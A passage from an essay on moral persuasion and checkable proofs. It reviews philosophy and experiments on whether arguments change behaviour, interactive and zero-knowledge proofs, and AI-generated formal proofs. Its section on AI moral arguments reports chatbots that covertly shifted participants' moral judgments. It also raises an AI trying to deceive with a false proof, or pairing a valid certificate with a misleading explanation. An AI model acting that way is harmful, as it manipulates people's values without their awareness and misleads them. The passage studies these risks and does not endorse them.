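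Up to this point the debate went much as Taylor describes, but his method works less well on people who share fewer of Mill's assumptions. He discusses certain Berber tribesmen who, on one account, may feel obliged to kill a kinswoman who has lost her honour. Mill's arguments would not move them. Taylor thinks they would first have to see their own society as one of many possible ones, and that it may take more than argument to bring this about. He insists that seeing this would still be a gain in knowledge. That is plausible, but someone may know a great deal about other societies and still believe that their own is right about honour.

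MacIntyre's account has a different weakness, because it depends on a crisis. Most of the politicians who voted against Mill had no equivalent of the cannonball. Parliament was working quite well by their own standards. Women had the most reason to disagree, but they had little say in those standards. A tradition can go centuries without a crisis if its members ignore the complaints of the people it harms.

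Opponents of suffrage could also have told a story of loss. In their version, households had once been united, with one vote each, until people forgot what a family was and divided them into competing individuals. I think few readers today would find this as convincing as the story of progress, but that is partly because we grew up after the change. Taylor himself thinks universal rights have almost certainly led to the loss of some goods that belonged to older ways of life. People who weigh family unity against equality must first agree about what is worth having, which physicists don't need to do to settle whether the cannonball needs a push.

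Taylor also does not claim that argument alone changed the position of women. Fifty-one years passed between Mill's proposal and the first British parliamentary election in which women could vote.

A reflective self could use Taylor's method one step at a time. At each step, it would only have to show the listener that the next view is better than his present one. But the listener can't judge in advance whether the later steps are gains, because that requires standards he doesn't yet have.

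### Values that people have to acquire first

Some changes are hard to argue for because the listener can't yet appreciate what the speaker is recommending. L. A. Paul's main example of such a change in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is having a first child. She argues that people cannot know beforehand what it will be like for them, and that it may change what they care about. A woman who tries to decide by imagining her life as a mother therefore can't put a reliable value on it, and if she has the child, she may later judge the decision by different priorities.

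Paul also imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and tell you that it is wonderful, though they can't explain why to a human. But they are vampires now, and you don't know whether to trust a vampire's opinion of being a vampire. Someone whose reflective self recommends a million years of reflection is in much the same position. Paul suggests that we can still rationally choose such an experience in order to discover what it is like, whether or not we enjoy it.

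Elizabeth Harman has replied that other people's testimony can tell us enough. A childless woman may know from her friends that she would be glad to have a child, even if she can't imagine how it would feel, and that may be a good reason to have one. But she would be taking her friends' word for the value of something she couldn't yet appreciate, so if they persuaded her, it would not show that a speaker can convey that value by argument.

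Agnes Callard thinks people can do more than trust the speaker or take a leap of faith. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. She knows that chocolate isn't her real reason for listening, and that she can't yet properly say what that reason is. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic because the student acts on it in anticipation of understanding it better.

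The music student is deliberately trying to acquire new values, unlike the woman who joined a choir for company and gradually came to care about singing in tune. A speaker might likewise persuade a listener to begin a long education before any argument could persuade him of its conclusion. The listener would still need some way to tell whether the education was working, since a cult recruit may also believe that understanding will come later. The music student, for example, may notice after a few months that the cellos are playing the opening tune upside down, and enjoy it. If she had no such experience in ten years of listening, she would have good reason to doubt her teacher.

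### Do moral arguments change what people do?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel spent several years trying to write arguments that would make people give more to charity. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared such arguments with a story about a child donors had helped, and with control texts such as a passage from a school physics book. In his attempts with colleagues up to 2020, moving stories raised donations but ordinary philosophical arguments never did.

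The arguments may just have been badly written, so Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a prize for a better one. Schwitzgebel announced the result in *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020). Participants had a one in ten chance of receiving $10 and decided beforehand how much of it they would give away. After testing 20 entries on about 2,500 people, the researchers compared the best five with the physics text. About 335 people read each argument and 471 read the physics text. The physics readers gave $2.58 on average, while the averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98. Individual donations varied widely, so these differences amount to between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

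In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer explain that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. They argue that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much. The reader only has to apply a concern they already have to a child they don't know.

*Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020), a post on an economics blog, remarks that the winning entry was the shortest and the least purely philosophical. The other four finalists were longer, and some were more abstract, but the researchers could not detect any difference in how well the five worked. *The Singer/Lindauer Entry Won! But Why?* (2020) criticizes the entry more seriously, for relying on the view that blindness is a tragedy in need of repair. An argument that starts from what readers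 accept can also gain from their prejudices. Taylor mentions a similar worry, that arguing from people's existing commitments will rule out radical criticism.

The researchers then tested all 90 arguments they had collected on about 9,000 people. In *what types of argument convince people* (2024), Schwitzgebel reports that six of them used a method he associates with the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, which starts from our response to someone close to us and extends it to similar people far away. Readers of those six gave $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the rest. But there were only six, and they differed from the others in many ways. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie and their colleagues found that arguments did better if they mentioned children, specific results or large benefits at low cost, while features such as answering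 objections helped less.

Giving away part of a possible $10 is a small sacrifice, and the experiment did not track what the donors did a month later. A teacher who commented on Schwitzgebel's post recalled students who began giving to charity after reading Singer, but those he later asked had stopped when the semester ended.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

A better test would follow people's behaviour for longer, without relying on what they say about it. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) did this with students in four large philosophy classes in California. About half read a ten-page article in which James Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat can't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film. The rest did the same with an article by Singer on giving to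 charity. Schwitzgebel predicted that the meat lesson would not detectably change what students ate, and his two co-authors predicted that it would.

In an anonymous survey of 1,032 students about a week later, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The groups' average answers differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 students also showed a difference. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the other. The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Only one student appeared to become vegetarian, so most of the change came from people eating somewhat less meat.

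The researchers also gave students free restaurant vouchers and found no difference between the groups. In each group, 10 per cent of the students who used their vouchers bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. Only a third of the students used them, so this test could easily have missed an effect.

All the assistants who taught the meat lesson were vegetarians, and many students had watched at least part of the film, which included scenes from factory farms, so something other than the argument may have changed them. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the lesson with 730 students. This time most of the assistants ate meat, and only half the discussion groups saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no detectable difference between groups that saw the film and groups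 that did not. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent among the 113 students whose receipts were available, and barely changed among 226 students who had not taken the classes. The share fell by about as much under assistants who ate meat. Without the film, it fell from 30 to 25 per cent, which was only just statistically detectable.

These results are good evidence that a reading and a discussion can affect what people eat, but weaker evidence of persuasion, because opinions and purchases were only loosely related. After the second lesson, meat appeared in 20 per cent of purchases by students who thought eating it was unethical and 26 per cent of purchases by those who didn't. The lesson may have put some students off meat without changing their minds about whether eating it was wrong.

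The pandemic prevented the researchers from following these students for a year or more. They describe a separate experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, in which 215 students heard a talk about either meat's effects on the climate and health or economic inequality. Those who heard about meat bought less of it at first but slowly returned to their old habits by the end of the year. But in a later paper, Jalil and colleagues reported a reduction that lasted three years. We can't tell from either result how long the effect of an argument about animal suffering would last.

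The charity lesson may even have backfired. Students who had read Singer's case against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Singer also co-wrote the entry that won the charity contest, but that entry was meant to persuade people to give away part of an unexpected $10, while the article was meant to persuade them to give up things they were used to having. People may accept a premise more readily when acting on it requires little sacrifice.

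### Moral arguments from AI

An AI can respond to each listener's own views, as Socrates did with the boy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot moved their judgments by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the control had no effect. Two weeks later, the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations. Participants' views on punishment did not change.

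These effects are several times larger than those of the meat lesson, but that doesn't mean the participants had better reasons for their new views. The chatbot made some judgments stricter and others more lenient, so its method seems to have worked in either direction. The participants did not realise it was trying to persuade them, and they found it no more convincing than the control. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) treats a lasting change as a sign that people have made a view their own, but this change lasted even though people hadn't noticed what caused it.

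*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can push a man off a footbridge to stop it. After reading AI-written arguments against their answers, 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgment about diverting the trolley and 37 per cent about pushing the man. Some might have changed their answers if someone had simply asked them to think again. People were no more stubborn about the footbridge, where feelings tend to be stronger, although the researchers had expected them to be.

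People who change their minds may change back when they hear the other side. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice in military decisions, found that robots influenced people as effectively as human advisers did. The advice shifted people's choices, but they often moved back towards their original preferences when they heard a different recommendation. If nobody argued with the chatbot's listeners during those two weeks, that may help explain why its effects lasted. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that AI can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but on that subject it can appeal to evidence about what happened.

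### From minutes to years

Nearly everyone already believes that it is bad for children to go blind and for animals to suffer, so none of these experiments asked people to learn a new way of thinking. The researchers chose to study meat partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unstable. Their results show that a short argument can move some people slightly in a direction they were already partly ready to go.

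An argument that takes years may depend on many such steps. If it has 100, and nine out of ten of the remaining listeners agree at each one, only about one listener in 38,000 will accept the conclusion. If the teacher then gives those who disagree at each step a second explanation, and it persuades nine out of ten of them, 99 per cent accept each step and 37 per cent of the original listeners reach the end. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether a teacher can find out where someone got stuck and try again. An experiment in which people read one page and then make a decision can't measure the effect of trying again.

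Professional ethicists are the best example we have of people who have listened to moral arguments for years. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it about as often. Studies of many other kinds of behaviour have also failed to find that ethicists act better than their colleagues. These comparisons are not experiments, since ethicists chose their careers, and ethicists have also heard the arguments on the other side. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that ethicists may already have made, as undergraduates, whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire. If he is right, the first few months of argument may change a person's behaviour more than the next thirty years.

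## Giving a proof that can be checked without being understood

Once Socrates had suggested the diagonal, the slave boy could count the half-squares for himself. A listener who can't go through a whole argument may still be able to check its conclusion in a similar way. Sometimes the speaker can offer a certificate, which is evidence for a claim that takes far less effort to check than to find. For example, the factors 89 and 97 are a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, and anyone who can multiply can check it.

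### Convincing someone who can't see the difference

Some certificates are conversations. Suppose Nora tells her colour-blind brother that two balls, which look identical to him, are red and green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and she will be wrong about half the time. After twenty correct answers he has good reason to believe her, although the balls still look identical to him.

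In 1986 the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson applied this idea to graphs. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points turns one into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, but no relabelling turns one into the other. This is easy to see with six points, but 100 points can be relabelled in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, too many to try.

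A prover who knows that two graphs are the same can simply hand over the right relabelling. To show that they differ, it might seem that the prover has to rule out every relabelling. The protocol avoids this:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph she started from.
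4. She compares the answer with her coin toss and begins again with a new toss.

If the graphs differ, the relabelled one matches only the graph it came from, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always identify that graph. If they are the same, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even unlimited computing power leaves the prover with a 1 in 2 chance of guessing right. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576, and the checker can make it smaller by adding rounds.

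She doesn't need to trust the prover, who may be a known liar, but she does need to keep her coin tosses secret. The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that any one liar gets through, so if a billion liars tried, about a thousand would succeed.

She has a reason to believe that the graphs differ, and she can weigh it for herself: a liar would almost certainly have slipped up by now. But she has no idea what the difference is, so her new belief rests on something between persuasion and deference.

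### How far such conversations can go

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that two classes of questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the questions for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a checker of any true "yes" in a conversation of reasonable length, with only a tiny chance of convincing her of a false one. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

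One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which two people take turns placing stones on a board. On a large board, no human could examine every reply to every move. But a prover who had done so could convince a beginner who had a computer that the position was won, without the beginner having to follow a single line of play.

The method turns the question into claims about polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials with no power higher than 100 can agree for at most 100 values of x. If the prover gives a wrong polynomial and the checker tests it at a random value out of a billion, the chance of missing the error is at most one in ten million. A prover who starts with a false claim has to support it with more false polynomials, and the checker can check the last one without the prover's help.

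The checker may also learn nothing except that the claim is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such "zero-knowledge" proofs in 1985. Suppose a prover knows a relabelling that turns one graph into another and wants to show that the graphs are the same without revealing the relabelling. He shuffles the labels of the first graph and sends the checker the result. She tosses a coin to choose one of the two original graphs and asks him to show how the shuffled graph matches it. If the originals are the same, he can always do this. If they differ, no graph matches both, so she has at least a 1 in 2 chance of catching him each time. She learns nothing about the relabelling, because she could have made each shuffled graph and its matching herself.

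Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, given secure encryption, anyone who holds a proof that a computer could check in reasonable time can demonstrate in zero knowledge that they hold it. So a reasoner with a million-year head start could convince us that it had proved a theorem without revealing any of the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians rarely believe a major theorem that none of them can explain, but the Riemann hypothesis has been a famous example since November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians know roughly how many to expect below any given size. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the real count strays from that expectation. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians had already proved hundreds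 of results that assume it.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note that described the argument in fragments, but no readable account. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers who unpacked the files counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

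Suppose a mathematician spent ten seconds on each line, which is very little time for a line she doesn't understand. She would need 170 million seconds, or about 47,000 hours. That is 24 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, and nearly four-fifths of the 60,000 hours that a keen listener might spend reading in a lifetime.

Reading the proof in prose would hardly have been quicker. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom said this surprised him more than the claim itself. A few days later, Alpöge called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), an article for the news site Futurism, puts the length at 60,000 pages. At an hour a page, reading that would still take 30 years of full-time work.

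The organisations behind Lean and its library Mathlib nevertheless confirmed the proof within a day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four tests. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out these tests eight days before the announcement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

One test is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of error was less likely with the Riemann hypothesis, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it before the proof existed,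 and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib.

The code also has to compile, which means a computer must process all of it without errors. This can require a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines that Claude had written to prove Fermat's theorem in Lean, his own computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people managed to compile the Riemann proof.

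The volunteers then had to check that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not an altered version of it. Two independent programs compared the statements and found that they matched.

Finally, each step has to follow from the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks this, but Buzzard points out that Lean's kernel had contained a mistake. The volunteers therefore also used checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. Two of these came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. All of them worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

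Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks, run at the University of Waterloo, finished on 21 November with no errors. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The proof was so long partly because of how Alpöge and Claude had found it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. At ten seconds a line, a mathematician could read it in a little over five working weeks, although its lines may be denser than the first proof's. Rubinstein checked that version too, and others have started rewriting the argument so that people can follow it.

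On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a very different proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours of its release several people had used AI models to find problems. McBurnett reports that some ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. People had excellent reason to believe the proof Alpöge announced, which nobody could read, and no good reason to believe Masullo's readable one.

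### Checking it yourself

A certificate can be far shorter than 17 million lines. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so two points never end up in the same place. This is obviously true in one dimension, where a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, but it is false in higher dimensions.

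Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge's counterexample is a map that has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. To check it, one calculates the determinant and puts the three points into the formulas, which others had done by the next morning. The calculation shows that the conjecture is false but gives no reason to have expected this. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

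Someone who does this algebra doesn't have to take anybody's word for the result, whereas most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis rely on other people's word because they have not run the checks. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, the Montreal mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean does part of the sceptic's job, but Friedman thinks mathematicians still need to be sceptics themselves.

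Friedman is right that believing the volunteers is a kind of deference, but it is much safer than deferring to the prover. Even if Alpöge had been a fraud and Claude had been trying to deceive everyone, the same checks would have exposed a false proof. Anyone who doubts the volunteers can repeat their work on a large computer, which isn't possible with galaxy Joe's opinion of his mirrors.

Certificates have also become much easier to produce. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it took people about 20 years of combined work to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Claude produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's theorem in 11 days. A speaker who already has a mathematical argument may therefore find it easier to give the listener a certificate than to explain the argument.

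### Does an unreadable proof count?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could pass these ideas on to other mathematicians, who used them to prove more. A proof of this kind also gives people a reason to believe the theorem without relying on testimony. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle each could check the argument alone. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof that nobody can follow can't give people such a reason.

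Alpöge's proof plainly qualifies as a proof under an older definition. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes David Hilbert's account from about a century ago, which defines a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Hilbert's definition does not require anyone to understand the list.

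One can also reply that belief is worth having even without understanding. Mathematicians who had spent years on results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now know that those results are true, and they did not need to understand the proof to know it. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares this to science. Newton's laws predicted where the planets would be and explained why, but a theory too big to fit in anyone's head might predict just as well and explain nothing. Zador suspects that what feels like understanding is having a theory small enough to run in one's head.

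This reply seems right about belief. If mathematicians adopted De Toffoli and Duede's definition, they would need another word for what Alpöge released, but they would have just as much reason to think the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians want. Unlike someone who has only the certificate, someone who understands a proof can adapt it to a new problem, notice when a related claim is likely to fail, and teach it to a student.

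A valid certificate also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's proof that a forced fluid can develop infinite speed. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. So a speaker could offer a valid certificate with a misleading explanation of why the claim is true, and the listener might wrongly trust the explanation too.

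### Why most moral questions have no certificate

All of these methods need a claim that someone can state exactly. The checker with the two graphs knows what would make them the same, and the experts who vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis could compare it with what Riemann meant. But to put into Lean the claim that killing some 200 million chickens a day is a moral catastrophe, somebody would have to define pain, say how much of it a chicken feels, and say how much makes a catastrophe.

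Exact definitions are hard to check even in mathematics. Buzzard discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Experts agree about these definitions, but people who disagree about chickens would also disagree about how to define a catastrophe, and a computer could not settle that for them.

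The two sides must also agree on what counts as a successful check. Mathematicians accept nearly the same axioms and rules of logic, so a proof that follows them is enough for all of them. Ethics has no agreed axioms, so a listener might have to hear two advocates attack each other's arguments and decide who was right, which takes the kind of judgment that a certificate makes unnecessary.

A certificate can still show that a conclusion follows from certain moral premises, or that some premises contradict one another. Suppose a man has compared 1,000 possible lives two at a time, making 499,500 judgments. Among them, he has judged a life of travel better than one of scholarship, scholarship better than raising a family, and raising a family better than travel. He might never notice that these judgments form a circle, but a more capable reasoner could find the three and show them to him, and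 he would see it at once.

He would then have to withdraw one of the three judgments or deny that "better than" has to work like "taller than". In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable. Anyone can check his proof, but people still disagree about which condition to drop.

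Conversations like Nora's have a similar weakness when the subject is value. Suppose galaxy Joe tells Carlsmith that two worlds of mirrors, which look alike to Carlsmith, differ enormously in how good they are. Carlsmith could secretly choose one, show it to galaxy Joe and ask which it is. Galaxy Joe would be right every time, because he can see how the mirrors are arranged. Carlsmith would learn that the worlds differ, but he would have no more reason than before to think the difference matters.

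## Turning a result into an explanation people can follow

Carlsmith needs an explanation if he wants to know why one world of mirrors is better than the other, because watching galaxy Joe tell them apart won't show him why. Mathematicians have a similar problem when a proof is correct but nobody can follow it. Some of them use the term "digestion" for the work of turning such a result into one that people understand. AI systems have recently produced many results that need digestion, so there is now some evidence about how long it takes and when it fails.

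### What an explanation adds to a proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Many mathematicians disliked the proof. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), thought this had little to do with doubt about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand why it was true as well as know that it was. He compared this to beginners with a computer printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that they didn't really want the list.

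Thurston also lists seven ways to think of a derivative, a basic idea of calculus. They include a rule for changing formulas, the slope of a graph, and speed at an instant. A student who knows only the rule can turn x³ into 3x². The student may still not realise that a graph of a car's distance against time is steepest when the car is going fastest, and a certificate that the rule is correct would not help with that.

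Thurston had a personal stake. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they said he had steered the discussion away from whether published results were reliable. They had a point, because a good explanation can make a false claim seem obvious. But when a computer can check the proof separately, mathematicians can judge the explanation by how much it helps them think.

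Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues that after solving a problem, mathematicians must also verify the solution, write it up clearly, persuade their colleagues to digest and accept it, and work it into the theory that students learn. By the end, a result should have "its right proof rather than its first proof". For example, students now usually learn Ruffini and Abel's theorem about fifth-degree equations from Évariste Galois's later theory, which also explains which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots.

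Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and the one AI can speed up least, because it requires broad agreement. AI can still look for shorter proofs, though people may not find them easier to follow.

An explanation can also be so smooth that it hides which steps are hard. If a recipe gave one short line to chopping the nuts and another to making the caramel, a beginner would not know that the caramel is the step likely to go wrong. Tao says that mathematicians often leave signs of difficulty in their proofs, such as an apology or an unusually careful intermediate step, so that readers know to slow down. AI may remove these signs. As a young man, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, annotating it in frustration, and came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by doing so. A reflective self that had forgotten what it once found hard might write an explanation without any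 signs of difficulty.

### The same proof for different audiences

Thurston estimated that a specialist can often explain an important new proof to another in the same area in a few minutes of conversation. A talk to a roomful of them takes an hour, and a paper of 15 or 20 pages takes a few hours or days to read. Conversation is fastest because people draw, wave their hands and ask about whatever they didn't follow. Mathematicians from other areas may stop following a talk in the first five minutes and sit silently through the other 55.

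At a workshop in 1980, Thurston explained one of his proofs to several kinds of specialist. He could convey some parts in two minutes to topologists, who study shapes that can stretch and bend, but analysts, who work with calculus and its extensions, needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts were quick to explain to the analysts but took an hour for the topologists. Some parts should have taken two minutes, but nobody present had the background to grasp them in less than an hour. So a speaker can't work out how long an argument will take to explain without knowing the audience.

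Thurston had learned this from an earlier failure. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston says they left because he had written his papers for readers who already shared his background, and because he had left other people little credit to win. He concluded that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding".

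Thurston worked differently on three-dimensional spaces, all of which he conjectured to have a certain geometric structure. He proved this for a large class of spaces, but put most of his effort into teaching the ideas behind the proof. He sent notes to about 1,200 people. Some readers told him that the notes were beautiful and that their seminar had spent three weeks on a single section. He was slow to publish theorems, which left room for others to find their own proofs. By the time he wrote the essay, many mathematicians were working in the field.

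This is one man's account of his own career, and he can't tell us which of the two changes mattered more. But it suggests that a far more capable reasoner who answered all of people's questions could discourage them from learning. They might do better with a few ideas and some problems to try for themselves.

### Results people have digested, and one they have not

The table compares three results from AI with one from a human mathematician.

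| Result | Who worked on it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| A program for a problem about shuffling cards, October 2025 | Five mathematicians | They found a new structure and described it in a paper by 3 January 2026 |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, 20 May 2026 | Human researchers | They used the method against another conjecture a week later |
| Proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, 6 October 2026 | Number theorists, including two whose techniques it used | They had unpacked the argument by 19 October |
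| Claimed proof of the abc conjecture, August 2012 | A small group of supporters and a few sceptical experts | Most number theorists do not accept it |

The card-shuffling program came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs and improves them by trial and error. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the five mathematicians wanted large values of a quantity that measures how complicated certain sets of shuffles are. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the number of cards was a power of two, such as 16, the program shrank to about five lines, which the mathematicians could analyse. The program was building hypercubes, the equivalents of cubes in higher dimensions. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for hypercubes, and people had studied the shuffles for 50 years without noticing them.

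The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers then adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Adapting the technique is better evidence that they understood it than a clear summary would be, since a person can summarise a method without being able to use it.

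The Riemann hypothesis says that the number of primes below x differs from the expected number by little more than the square root of x, or x to the power ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version that allows a larger power, as long as it is fixed and below 1. OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker version along with 376 other results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how Maksym Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other number theorists worked through the argument. They traced it to ideas they already knew, including techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered, and began to work out its consequences. The proof connected old concepts in ways nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had expected any proof to need new ones.

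The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, such as 5 + 27 = 32. The different primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is slightly less than 32. The conjecture is, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than this product. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof in four long papers, based on a theory he built himself. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) uses it as an example of a proof that only a handful of people can verify or understand.

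In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that an essential step did not follow, and he replied that they had oversimplified his theory. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but this changed few minds. Most number theorists can't say from their own reading whether Mochizuki has explained a correct proof badly or has no proof. A version that a computer could check would settle that, even if it were no easier to read.

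These cases suggest that the number of new concepts matters more than whether a human or a machine found the result. AI may still have habits that make its proofs harder to follow. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results they cited. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and they were more likely to differ from human proofs on harder propositions.

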